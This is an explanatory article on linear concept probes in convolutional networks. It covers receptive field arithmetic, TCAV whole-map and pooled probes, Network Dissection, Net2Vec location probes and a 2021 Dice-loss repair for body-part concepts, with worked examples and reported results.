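# Linear concept probes on convolutional layers and the role of receptive field size

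## Convolutional layers, concept directions and receptive fields

A linear concept probe is a small classifier that tests whether a trained neural network's internal numbers carry information about a concept such as "wheel" or "striped". The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers treat the list of weights as the concept's direction inside the network.

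In a convolutional network, a kind of network designed for images, the activations keep the image's spatial layout, so some correspond to the top left corner and others to the middle. Anyone building a probe has to choose how much of that layout to give it. Each activation depends only on a certain region of the image, called its receptive field, which limits the information the activation can carry.

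### From image to activation map

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers at each pixel, for red, green and blue. A neural network turns these numbers into an answer such as "zebra" through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the previous layer's output. Training adjusts the weights in that arithmetic until the answers on example images are mostly right.

A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position and computes each output only from nearby pixels. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calculates that a layer mapping a one-megapixel grid to another of the same size needs 10¹² weights if every output depends on every pixel. Using the same weights at every position reduces this to 4 million. Ignoring pixels more than Δ steps from the current position, where Δ is usually below 10, reduces it further to about 4Δ², a few hundred at most.

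Its weights sit in small blocks, the kernels. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe the procedure. The kernel slides across the input, and at each stop the layer multiplies every kernel weight by the input number underneath it and sums the products. One kernel yields one grid of outputs, a channel. A layer has many kernels and hence many channels, and each kernel spans all the channels of its input. With X for the input, Y for the output, V for the weights and u for a constant:

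Y[i, j, d] = u_d + Σ_a Σ_b Σ_c V[a, b, c, d] · X[i + a, j + b, c]

Here i and j give the position, a and b run over the rows and columns of the kernel, c runs over the input channels, and d is the output channel. Many networks then replace negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU.

A convolutional layer's output for one image is the *activation map*, an array of C channels by H rows by W columns. Each *location*, a row-and-column position in that array, holds a vector of C numbers. Because the layer applies the same kernel at every location, shifting the image shifts the activation map with it (translation equivariance).

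The number of rows and columns in the map depends on stride, padding and pooling. The stride is the distance the kernel moves between stops, so a stride of 2 roughly halves the width and height of the output. Padding is a border of zeros around the input. With one ring of zeros, a 3×3 kernel with stride 1 returns a map as large as its input. A pooling layer slides a window over each channel and keeps one number per stop, the largest value in max pooling or the mean in average pooling. For an input of width i, a kernel of width k, padding p and stride s, the output width is ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. A 3×3 convolution with stride 1 and padding 1 turns a 48-pixel-wide image into a map with 48 columns, and 2×2 pooling with stride 2 reduces these to 24.

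### Concepts and their labels

In the survey *Concept Embedding Analysis*, Schwalbe (2022) defines a concept as any notion that natural language can describe and that people can use to label an image or part of one. This includes scenes, whole objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours.

The two main kinds of label are image-level labels, which record whether the concept occurs anywhere in the picture, and pixel masks, or segmentation masks, which record which pixels belong to it. Broden, an image collection that many of these studies use, has both. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, worked with 1,189 of its concepts. All of them had image-level labels, but only 682 had masks; scenes and textures have none. Researchers can also work without a ready-made collection. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define a concept by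 a set of example images, in some experiments as few as 30 from a search engine, and use random pictures as the contrast.

### The probe and its direction

To build a probe, a researcher runs images with and without the concept through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and records the activations z in one layer. The researcher then looks for a weight vector v and a number b such that

v·z + b > 0 when the concept is present, and v·z + b < 0 when it is absent.

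The product v·z is calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With only two channels, v = (2, −1) and b = −1, the activations (2, 1) score 2 and count as "present", while (1, 3) score −2 and count as "absent". The usual way to find v and b is logistic regression, which converts the score s into a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and adjusts v and b to make the known labels as probable as possible. The main alternative is a support vector machine, which finds the dividing surface with the widest gap to the nearest examples.

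That surface consists of all activations whose score is zero. It is a line when z has two entries, a plane when it has three, and a hyperplane when it has more. If z₁ and z₂ both lie on the surface, then v·(z₁ − z₂) = 0, so v is perpendicular to the surface (its *normal*). Moving the activations parallel to the surface does not change the score. Moving them along v raises the score more than a step of the same length in any other direction, which is why v is interpreted as the direction of the concept. Kim and colleagues named v the concept activation vector, or CAV; *concept vector* is the shorter term.

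Multiplying v and b by ten changes none of the probe's classifications, so only the direction of v matters. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes that separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts they tried. When separation is perfect, plain logistic regression has no best length for v, which can grow without limit. They therefore divided v by its length, keeping only its direction. They also assumed that the network encodes a concept as a direction, while acknowledging research on encodings that no single weighted sum can capture.

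### What a successful probe shows

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the first examples of probing to language research in 2015 and notes that Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the same idea for vision at about the same time as several language groups. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because they measure the network without changing it. Their probes predicted the network's own output classes, though they pointed out that any other label would work. Kim and colleagues replaced these classes with human concepts.

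In Alain and Bengio's tests on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the linear probes' error rate fell from 94% in an early layer to 31% in the last layer tested. The error fell because the answer became easier to extract with a weighted sum, even though a layer can only pass on or lose information about the image. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is *linearly readable* in that layer. This can happen without any learning: in a digit-recognition network before training, random layers already reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

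A probe's accuracy does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov explains that researchers train the network and the probe separately, so the probe's accuracy is no evidence about what later layers do with the same activations. Some of what a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). A network can also use information that a probe extracts only weakly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both mismatches in vision transformers (a different family of image networks) on a counting task. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects' positions influenced the network's count, although a linear probe could extract the count only weakly. In the last layer, a probe at those positions recovered the count accurately, but the activations there did not influence the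 answer.

### The receptive field

*Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (Long, Zhang and Darrell, 2014) defines the receptive field of a unit as the set of input pixels that have a path to it through the network. Changing a pixel outside that set cannot change the unit's value. All channels at one location share a receptive field, which can therefore be called the receptive field of that location.

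Its width follows from the kernel sizes and strides. Write r_l for the width after layer l, k_l for the width of that layer's kernel and s_l for its stride. Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021), in *Should You Go Deeper?*, give the rule, which starts from r₀ = 1 because a pixel depends on itself alone:

r_l = r_(l−1) + (k_l − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_(l−1))

A kernel of width k covers k neighbouring locations in the previous layer. The first location has a receptive field r_(l−1) pixels wide, and each of the other k − 1 locations widens the region by the distance between neighbouring locations. In image pixels, that distance is the product of all earlier strides.

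Take a network of three blocks, each with a 3×3 convolution (stride 1, padding 1) and then 2×2 pooling with stride 2, and give it images 48 pixels wide:

| Layer | Kernel width | Product of earlier strides | Receptive field (pixels) | Distance between neighbouring locations (pixels) | Map width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 + 2×1 = 3 | 1 | 48 |
| Pooling 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 + 1×1 = 4 | 2 | 24 |
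| Convolution 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 + 2×2 = 8 | 2 | 24 |
| Pooling 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 + 1×2 = 10 | 4 | 12 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 + 2×4 = 18 | 4 | 12 |
| Pooling 3 | 2 | 4 | 18 + 1×4 = 22 | 8 | 6 |

The early layers each add a pixel or two to the width of the receptive field. The third convolution adds eight with the same 3×3 kernel size, because adjacent inputs to the kernel are four pixels apart in the image.

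Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the same result as a single sum and explain how other parts of a network affect receptive field size. Pooling is calculated exactly like convolution, as in the table. ReLU works on one location at a time, so it doesn't enlarge the receptive field. Padding doesn't change the size either, but at the edge of the image part of the receptive field covers the added zeros. If a network has several paths from input to output, as ResNet-50 does, its receptive field is the largest one among those paths.

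Richter and colleagues call the receptive field the natural upper limit on the size of the features a unit can extract. In large networks, this limit can exceed the width of the input image. Araujo and colleagues calculate receptive fields of 195 pixels for the final map of AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50, three well-known image classifiers listed from oldest to newest. Alain and Bengio fed ResNet-50 images 224 pixels wide, so a location near the middle of its last map can in principle depend on every pixel. In practice, most of the influence comes from a smaller central part of the receptive field, called the *effective receptive field*. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) described it in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

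### Receptive field and footprint

A location can also be matched to a much smaller piece of the image, its *footprint*, which is the square it covers when the activation map is stretched to the size of the image. After the third convolution in the example, 12 columns stretch over 48 pixels, so the footprint is 4 pixels wide. The receptive field of the same location is 18 pixels wide and extends 7 pixels beyond the footprint on every side. Neighbouring receptive fields share 14 of their 18 pixel columns, while the footprints touch without overlapping.

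A block of locations also has a receptive field wider than its footprint. A 3×3 window after the third convolution has a footprint 12 pixels wide and a receptive field 18 + 2×4 = 26 pixels wide. The difference is larger in the AlexNet-like network of Long and colleagues, where neighbouring locations in the fifth convolutional layer are 16 pixels apart and each has a receptive field 163 pixels wide.

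The receptive field and the footprint are easy to confuse, partly because the literature uses the terms inconsistently. *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) uses "receptive field" for a window scaled up to image size, which is the footprint. The distinction matters when comparing a probe's output with a pixel mask, because the probe may mark a 4-pixel square as "wheel" based on pixels outside it.

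### What to give the probe

The last activation map of ResNet-50 has 7×7 locations with 2,048 channels each. Kim and colleagues would flatten such a map into one long vector and train a *whole-map probe*, with a separate weight for every channel at every location: 100,352 weights, and one answer per image. Fong and Vedaldi's *location probe* takes one location at a time and applies the same 2,048 weights everywhere, which gives an answer for each location. Schwalbe and Schels use a *window probe*, which takes a block of neighbouring locations and again applies the same weights everywhere; a 3×3 window would need 18,432. (A *pooled probe* first sums or averages each channel over all locations, and so gives one answer per image from 2,048 weights.)

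Researchers who use these designs disagree on four questions. The first is whether a layer's receptive field prevents any probe on a single location from detecting some concepts. The second is whether the training data determine one direction for a concept or many different directions separate the examples equally well. The third is whether "wheel" should have the same direction in the top left corner of the image as in the bottom right. The fourth is whether a probe trained on pixel masks finds a direction closer to the concept than a probe trained on image-level labels does.

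## First view: train one classifier on the whole activation map

Kim and colleagues wanted to measure how much a concept such as "striped" matters when a network recognises zebras. The common tool at the time was the saliency map, which gives every pixel of a single picture an importance weight. It shows which region mattered, but not which property of that region. They proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which gives one number for how much a concept matters across a whole class of images. They designed it so that people with little machine learning expertise could test any concept they had pictures of, without retraining the network.

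### The procedure

TCAV starts from a whole-map probe. For stripes and zebras, the steps are:

1. Collect a set of images that show stripes and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record one layer's activation map for each image.
3. Flatten each map, which means writing its C×H×W numbers as one long list, always in the same order.
4. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups of lists apart. Its normal, scaled to length 1, is the concept vector v. (The original software uses a linear support vector machine by default, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025).)
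5. Run zebra images through the network and calculate, for each one, whether the zebra score rises or falls when the layer's activations move a tiny step along v.
6. Report the fraction of zebra images for which it rises.

The zebra score in step 5 is the network's raw output for that class, before any conversion into a probability. Write h(z) for the score that the later layers calculate from the activations z. The gradient ∇h(z) lists how fast the score changes with each activation, and the directional derivative along v is

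S = ∇h(z)·v

Suppose the layer had only two activations and v = (0.8, 0.6). An image with gradient (0.5, −0.2) gives S = 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, so a step towards "striped" raises its zebra score. An image with gradient (0.1, −0.4) gives S = 0.08 − 0.24 = −0.16. If these were the only two zebra images, the TCAV score would be 0.5. In general, for a class k with images X_k:

TCAV score = (number of images in X_k with S > 0) / (number of images in X_k)

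Unlike a plain probe, TCAV uses a derivative, so S depends directly on what the later layers do with the activations. But S measures those layers' sensitivity to v, which is sensitivity to stripes only if v is the direction of stripes.

Because the score counts only signs, an image with S = 0.001 counts as much as one with S = 10. Kim and colleagues mentioned that one could use the size of S instead. *α-TCAV* (2026) attributes large variance in the scores to counting only signs. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues point out that no non-linear step follows the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. The gradient there is the same for every image, so the score of any single concept vector must be exactly 0 or 1. They don't run TCAV on that layer.

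### The significance test

Any two sets of images will yield a concept vector with a TCAV score, even if both sets are random. To catch meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, with a new set of random images each time. They then used a two-sided t-test, which compares the average score's distance from 0.5 with the spread of the scores. They also halved the significance threshold as a Bonferroni correction for multiple testing.

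Later users train fewer vectors. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 per concept, each with the same concept images and a different random set. They also train a second group of vectors to separate one random set from another, and test whether the two groups' average scores differ, requiring a p-value below 0.01. This replaces the assumed reference of 0.5, although the random vectors' average is often very close to 0.5. *E-TCAV* (2026) also uses 30 vectors, with a p-value threshold of 0.05.

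The textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* works through the zebra example with 50 images per set and ten random sets. "Striped" and "zigzagged" pass the test, and "dotted" fails.

The test can detect an unlucky draw of random images but not a poor set of concept images, since every run uses the same concept images. A vector that barely captures its concept can therefore still pass. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced the yes-or-no labels with measurements of cell nuclei in breast tissue and fitted a linear regression to the flattened activations. For one shape measurement, the Euler number, the regression explained almost none of the variation on average, and they suspected that its vectors were random directions. TCAV's test still gave it a p-value of 0.01, while a score that also accounted for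 the quality of the fit gave 1.0.

### Relative concept vectors

Zigzags look a lot like stripes, so it is not very surprising that "zigzagged" passes the test for zebras. Kim and colleagues observed that the vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular. Moving along one vector then also means moving partly along the other.

Their remedy is the *relative concept vector*. The analyst replaces the random images with images of the competing concepts, so the classifier has to separate striped images from a mixture of dotted and meshed ones. The resulting direction captures what distinguishes stripes from dots and meshes, and leaves out much of what all three share as textures. Many of the original experiments used relative vectors. With these vectors, a high score for "striped" means that stripes favour the class compared with dots and meshes,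 and the score could change with a different set of competitors.

### The case for image-level labels

A whole-map probe needs one label per image, so someone can create its training data by sorting pictures into two folders. Pixel masks take more work because someone has to trace an outline in every picture, and many of Broden's concepts have no masks.

A mask would make little sense for concepts like "rainy" or "kitchen", which describe a whole picture. The evidence for them may be spread over the whole image, and a whole-map probe can combine it. Because the probe has separate weights for each location, it can also use the layout, such as sky above and sand below.

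In a more extreme case from ecology, de la Brosse, Garreau and colleagues (2026) assembled 653 drone image patches for 15 landscape concepts in *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI*. They used the patches to study networks that predict where two groups of aquatic insects live. Many of the landscape features were impossible to identify by eye. Vegetation hid the wetlands and tree cover hid the streams, so the researchers took both from hand-drawn maps of the water network. They took the organic fields from an official register. An annotator looking only at the image could hardly have outlined these features, but it was easy to assign the patch a label.

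The method also makes S easy to compute, because the concept vector and the gradient of the class score each have one entry for every activation in the layer. S is their dot product, so there is no need to decide where in the image to apply the concept.

### Early demonstrations and current use

In one of the original demonstrations, from 2017–18, Kim and colleagues used just 30 images per concept to test which concepts mattered for the class "dumbbell" in GoogLeNet, a 2015 image classifier. "Arms" scored higher than the other concepts, which matched earlier visualisations of the class showing an arm holding the weight.

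A second experiment compared TCAV scores with an approximate ground truth. The researchers wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each one had relied on the picture itself. For cabs, all four had relied on the picture more than on the caption, and the TCAV scores matched this result. For cucumbers, networks trained with more wrong captions had relied more on the picture, and the picture's TCAV score rose too. Fifty people who tried to identify the more important cue from saliency maps were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

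Much of the current work is medical. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that sorts endoscopy images into normal and abnormal. The concept "polyp" scored 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones in all 20 runs, and "instrument" was not significant. Both results made medical sense, since all the abnormal test images contained polyps and instruments appeared in both groups. Five gastroenterologists reviewed the scores; three liked them and two did not. The researchers concluded that none of the explanation methods they tested was ready for clinical use, but that the methods could help developers.

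Other researchers have applied the idea beyond ordinary image classifiers. *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* checks a heart-disease model against nine sets of clinical concepts, and *TPCAV* adapts the method to DNA sequences. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) applies concept vectors and directional derivatives to models that process both images and text, and uses another model to label the images. However, the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) says that TCAV "remains largely research-focused" in pathology. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* suggests that the need to supply example sets may have slowed its adoption in medical imaging.

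The most demanding recent test comes from Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They trained 16 classifiers to detect one skin feature each, so the right answer was known in advance. TCAV passed if, in at least six of eight settings, that feature had the highest average score and its score differed significantly from those of random vectors. It passed for 11 of the 16 classifiers. A rival method, which uses a generative model to add a feature to an image and records how the classifier's output changes, passed for all 16.

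TCAV passed for 11 of the 12 convolutional networks and for none of the four vision transformers. That is a fairly good record for convolutional layers, although the 12 networks cover only four skin features. But the researchers tested the version of TCAV in Captum, a software library for explaining networks, on only three of the 16 classifiers, and it passed for none of them. Of the scores it produced in the study, 95.8% were exactly 0 or 1. The researchers' own TCAV implementation also gave a less encouraging result on a classifier with shuffled melanoma labels, which had nothing real to learn. Its largest effect there was still 83% of the typical value for real melanoma classifiers.

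### The number of weights

A whole-map probe has C×H×W weights, or 100,352 for the last activation map of ResNet-50. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) fitted such probes on 60 concept images and 60 random images, which is a typical number. With that many images, a probe on the last map has about 836 weights per image, so the data may not determine a single direction. Earlier layers are often larger, and the ResNet-50 layers in their experiments averaged 341,197 activations.

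Training is also slow. One support vector machine on ResNet-50 took 135 seconds on average, so the 30 vectors for a significance test would take more than an hour per concept and layer. Schmalwasser and colleagues skip the classifier training and subtract the average of all the activations from the average of the concept images' activations. This took 1.1 seconds and separated concept images from random ones about as well (89% accuracy against 87%). The resulting vector still has 100,352 entries.

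### The pooled probe

The pooled probe is smaller and still uses image-level labels. Its input is usually just each channel's average, so it needs 2,048 weights for the same layer. An early example is *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019), where averaging was one of two optional ways to compress the activations before training the concept classifiers.

Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, gave two reasons for pooling. Flattened maps can run to millions of numbers, and flattening treats neighbouring locations as if they had nothing to do with each other. They repeated the breast tissue regressions with 300 image patches and compared flattening with average pooling and with max pooling, which keeps each channel's largest value. R² is the share of the variation in a measurement that the regression explains. The last three rows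 are measures of texture:

| Measurement of the nuclei | First layer: flattened | First layer: average | First layer: maximum | Last layer tested: flattened | Last layer tested: average | Last layer tested: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Contrast | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Angular second moment | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
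| Correlation | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

In the late layer, both kinds of pooling beat flattening on every measurement and used a small fraction of the weights. In the first layer, average pooling lost the signal completely. That doesn't seem to happen in general, since the same group got R² values of 0.56 to 0.72 from average-pooled first-layer activations on images of retinal blood vessels. Still, it's probably worth checking the fit before relying on pooling in an early layer.

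Pooling makes the math slightly less convenient. The concept vector has 2,048 entries but the gradient still has 100,352, so the researcher has to sum the gradient over all locations before multiplying the two. This amounts to taking the same small step at every location. Some networks don't need this extra step because they already do the averaging. The smallest convolutional network that de la Brosse and colleagues studied averages each channel before the layer they chose, so their concept vectors for it are pooled.

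A whole-map or pooled probe can detect a wheel in a photograph but can't locate it. Schwalbe notes that image-level labels make a concept hard to locate, even with attention maps.

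## Second view: train one classifier that is applied at every location

A location probe makes a separate prediction for each location, so it can show where a wheel is, while a whole-map probe can only show whether one is present. The predictions form a coarse map of the concept, which a researcher can compare with a hand-drawn mask.

### Single channels and the Broden dataset

The method grew out of *Network Dissection* (2017), in which Bau, Zhou and colleagues set out to count how many individual channels in a network match a concept that people have a word for. They needed images with many kinds of label, so they merged five existing collections into Broden, the "broadly and densely labelled" dataset, which has over 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts, including 584 objects, 234 object parts and 32 materials. They merged synonyms, ignored position words such as "left", and dropped any label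 with fewer than ten images. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

Network Dissection involves no training. For each channel, Bau and colleagues:

1. ran all the images through the network and recorded the channel's value at every location;
2. found the threshold that only 0.5% of those values exceed;
3. stretched the channel's map to the size of the image and marked the pixels above the threshold;
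4. compared the marked pixels with the mask of every concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that both masks cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Bau and colleagues added up both areas over the dataset before dividing. Fong and Vedaldi later named this the *set IoU*. With P for the predicted mask and M for the true one:

set IoU = Σ |P ∩ M| / Σ |P ∪ M|

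Suppose the wheel in one image covers 100 pixels and the prediction covers 80, of which 60 are on the wheel, so the union is 120. In a second image, the wheel covers 10 pixels and the prediction covers 20 pixels elsewhere, so the overlap is 0 and the union is 30. The set IoU is 60/150 = 0.40. Averaging the two images' IoUs would give 0.25, because the missed small wheel would count as much as the large one.

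Bau and colleagues called a channel a detector for a concept if its score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a channel that marks only 0.5% of the locations can't score highly on a common concept. If sky covered 5% of the total image area, such a channel would score only about 0.1 even if every pixel it marked were sky.

By this standard, early layers of AlexNet mostly had detectors for colours and textures, while detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth and last convolutional layer. Human raters agreed with 71% of the method's labels for interpretable channels in that layer, compared with 91% of the labels that other people had written.

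The researchers also replaced the layer's 256 channels with 256 random mixtures of them. This is a rotation of the activation space, so it loses no information, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Individual channels are therefore better aligned with concepts than random directions. The experiment did not test whether a mixture chosen for a particular concept would detect that concept better than the best single channel.

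### Net2Vec: a weighted sum of channels

Fong and Vedaldi had a simple reason to expect that it would. A layer with 256 channels can't have a separate channel for each of 1,197 concepts, so at least some concepts must share channels. In Net2Vec, they therefore trained one weight per channel for each concept. The procedure is:

1. At each location, replace every channel's activation z_k with 1 if it exceeds the channel's threshold T_k and with 0 if it doesn't. The thresholds are again the top 0.5%.
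2. Multiply these ones and zeros by the weights v_k and add up the products.
3. Convert the sum into a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ, the formula that logistic regression also uses.
4. Stretch the resulting map to the size of the mask (upsampling).
5. Compare the two and adjust the weights.

For one location, the first three steps are

p = σ( Σ_k v_k · [z_k > T_k] )

where the square brackets stand for 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. Take three channels with thresholds 5, 3 and 4 and weights v = (2, −1, 0.5). A location with activations (6, 1, 7) becomes (1, 0, 1), which gives a sum of 2.5 and p = 0.92. A location with activations (2, 8, 1) becomes (0, 1, 0), which gives −1 and p = 0.27. The probe marks locations with p above 0.5, which here means a sum above zero, since the formula has no constant b. Step 2 is a 1×1 convolution with a single kernel, and that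 kernel is the concept vector.

Most concepts cover a small part of the image, so a probe could get most pixels right by never marking anything. Fong and Vedaldi counteract this with a weight α, which is 1 minus the average share of the image that the concept covers. With y = 1 for pixels on the concept and y = 0 for the rest, the loss that training tries to minimise is, for each pixel,

−[ α · p · y + (1 − α) · (1 − p) · (1 − y) ]

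If wheels cover 5% of the image on average, then α = 0.95, and a wheel pixel counts 19 times as much as a background pixel. Fong and Vedaldi call this a weighted cross-entropy, although the formula leaves out the logarithms of a true cross-entropy. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, call it a "pseudo-BCE" (binary cross-entropy). They note that it isn't convex, so training could get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

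Every training image for a concept contains that concept, so the negative examples are the other locations in the same images. TCAV instead takes its negatives from random images. Fong and Vedaldi trained each probe with stochastic gradient descent for 30 passes through the images, using batches of 64 images and a learning rate of 0.0001. They also trained pooled probes for comparison.

### One channel or many

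Fong and Vedaldi trained location probes for the concepts that had masks, and pooled probes for all the concepts in their study. They tested all five convolutional layers of AlexNet and one late layer each of VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They also tested the last convolutional layer of five AlexNets trained without human labels, for example by tracking objects in videos.

To make the comparison fair, they picked the best single channel for each concept on the training images and scored it on separate validation images. The table gives the share of concepts for which the weighted combination did at least as well as that channel in AlexNet:

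| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location probe (set IoU) | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Pooled probe (accuracy) | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'*, report that combining channels improved set IoU by up to 0.4. The best single channel for "train" in the fifth layer illustrates the problem that combining channels fixes. When they sorted images by how strongly each one activated that channel, the first picture of a train came 27th.

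The combination did worse than the best single channel on about a quarter of the concepts in the fifth layer, even though it could have given all its weight to that channel. Fong and Vedaldi attributed this to training. The affected concepts either had very few examples, so the probe overfitted, or covered around 1% of the image or less. AlexNet's fifth layer has only 13×13 locations, so objects that small are hard to outline. Resolution also explains why GoogLeNet's last layer, with 7×7 locations, did worse than VGG-16's, with 14×14. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with 14×14 locations did better than VGG-16.

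To find out how many channels a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the channels with the largest weights and retrained the probes. In the fifth layer, location probes did best with 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Most pooled probes stopped improving at around 50. Adding more channels made the location probes worse for parts and materials, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to less stable training with more weights. The 8 therefore probably reflects how many channels their training could handle rather than how many carry information about parts.

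A single channel can also respond to several concepts. Channel 66 in the fifth layer had a set IoU of about 0.2 for each of "horse", "sheep" and "cow", and seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals. Another channel responded to bicycles, steering wheels, labyrinths and paisley patterns.

### Similarity between concept vectors

Every location probe on a layer has C weights, one per channel, in the same order, so the probes are easy to compare. Fong and Vedaldi used cosine similarity, the dot product v₁·v₂ divided by the lengths of both vectors. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

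The two kinds of probe gave different neighbours for the same word. For location probes, the vectors closest to "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73). For pooled probes, they were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). The vectors closest to "wheel" were "bicycle" (0.86) and "motorbike" (0.66) for location probes, and "headlight" (0.66) and "car" (0.53) for pooled probes. Pooled probes probably link things that appear in the same picture because their labels only record what the picture contains. A location probe has to separate the dog from the rest of its picture, so the surroundings are less useful.

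Fong and Vedaldi also added and subtracted vectors, as researchers had done earlier with words. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" came closest to "sky" among hundreds of candidates, and "tree" minus "wood" came closest to "plant", but the similarities were only 0.17 and 0.36.

### The case for location probes

The main argument for this approach is that it provides more training examples per weight. With 120 images and the last activation map of ResNet-50, a whole-map probe has about 836 weights per example, while a location probe has 49 × 120 = 5,880 examples for 2,048 weights. The ratio is often even better in other networks. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) gives typical figures of 500 or fewer weights and 256 or more locations per image, so ten images provide at least 2,560 examples, about five for every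 weight.

These figures somewhat overstate how much training data the probe has, because neighbouring locations have overlapping receptive fields and often show parts of the same object. Fifty locations on one dog therefore provide less information than fifty different dogs. The location probe still has far fewer weights to fit, and every image automatically supplies negative examples.

Schwalbe and colleagues also give a reason to restrict the probe. A photograph already contains all the information about its concepts, since people can label it. A powerful enough probe could therefore find "dog" in the raw pixels, and we would learn nothing about the network from its success. Limiting the probe to one weighted sum of C numbers leaves most of the computation to the network.

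Using the same weights everywhere also suits the translation equivariance of convolutional layers. If a wheel moves across the image, a location probe will detect it in the new position even if no training image had a wheel there. The probe will also run on images of a different size, whereas a whole-map probe needs exactly H×W locations.

Finally, a researcher can see where the probe responds. If a probe for "car" also marks the road under the car, the map will show it, but a single answer per image would not. Fong and Vedaldi recommended looking at typical and poor cases as well as the best ones. In the poor cases, single channels often marked nothing, while the weighted combinations usually still gave a recognisable outline.

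Training this classifier requires masks, which Broden's scenes and textures lack. TCAV's sensitivity test also doesn't carry over directly, because moving activations along v now requires choosing which locations to change. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, left that problem to future work.

### Object parts and the 2021 repair

Schwalbe wanted to check networks that detect pedestrians for automated driving, which requires probes for arms, legs and other body parts. The original Net2Vec was nearly useless for these. Its average set IoU for object parts was below 0.05. Schwalbe reproduced this result and pointed out that a probe can reach this score by marking every pixel.

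An all-white mask overlaps the true mask over the concept's whole area, and the union of the two masks is the whole image. If feet cover 4% of the area of the pictures they appear in, the all-white mask scores 0.04.

Net2Vec's loss also does little to discourage such masks. For a concept that covers 4% of the image, any constant mask, from all black to all white, gets an average loss of −0.038. A perfect mask gets −0.077, so finding the feet perfectly lowers the loss by less than 0.04. For an object that covers 40% of the image, a perfect mask lowers the loss by 0.24.

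Schwalbe tried a series of changes on AlexNet and VGG-16 with five body parts from Broden, and settled on these:

| Setting | Net2Vec (2018) | Schwalbe (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Thresholded at the top 0.5% | Used as they are |
| Loss | Weighted cross-entropy (without logarithms) | Dice loss |
| Training method | Stochastic gradient descent | Adam |
| Batch size | 64 | 8 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
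| Passes through the data | 30 | At most 5 |

The Dice loss measures overlap directly. With M for the true mask and P for the predicted one, and sums over all the pixels of an image, it is

Dice loss = 1 − 2 Σ (M · P) / (Σ M + Σ P)

For the feet, an all-white mask now has a loss of 1 − 0.08/1.04 = 0.92 and a perfect mask has a loss of 0, so the reward for finding the feet is no longer tiny. Adam probably helps for a related reason. It adapts its steps to the size of the gradients, so a small loss slows it down less. Schwalbe chose the training method first, then the batch size and learning rate, and the loss last, so the experiments don't show how much each change contributed.

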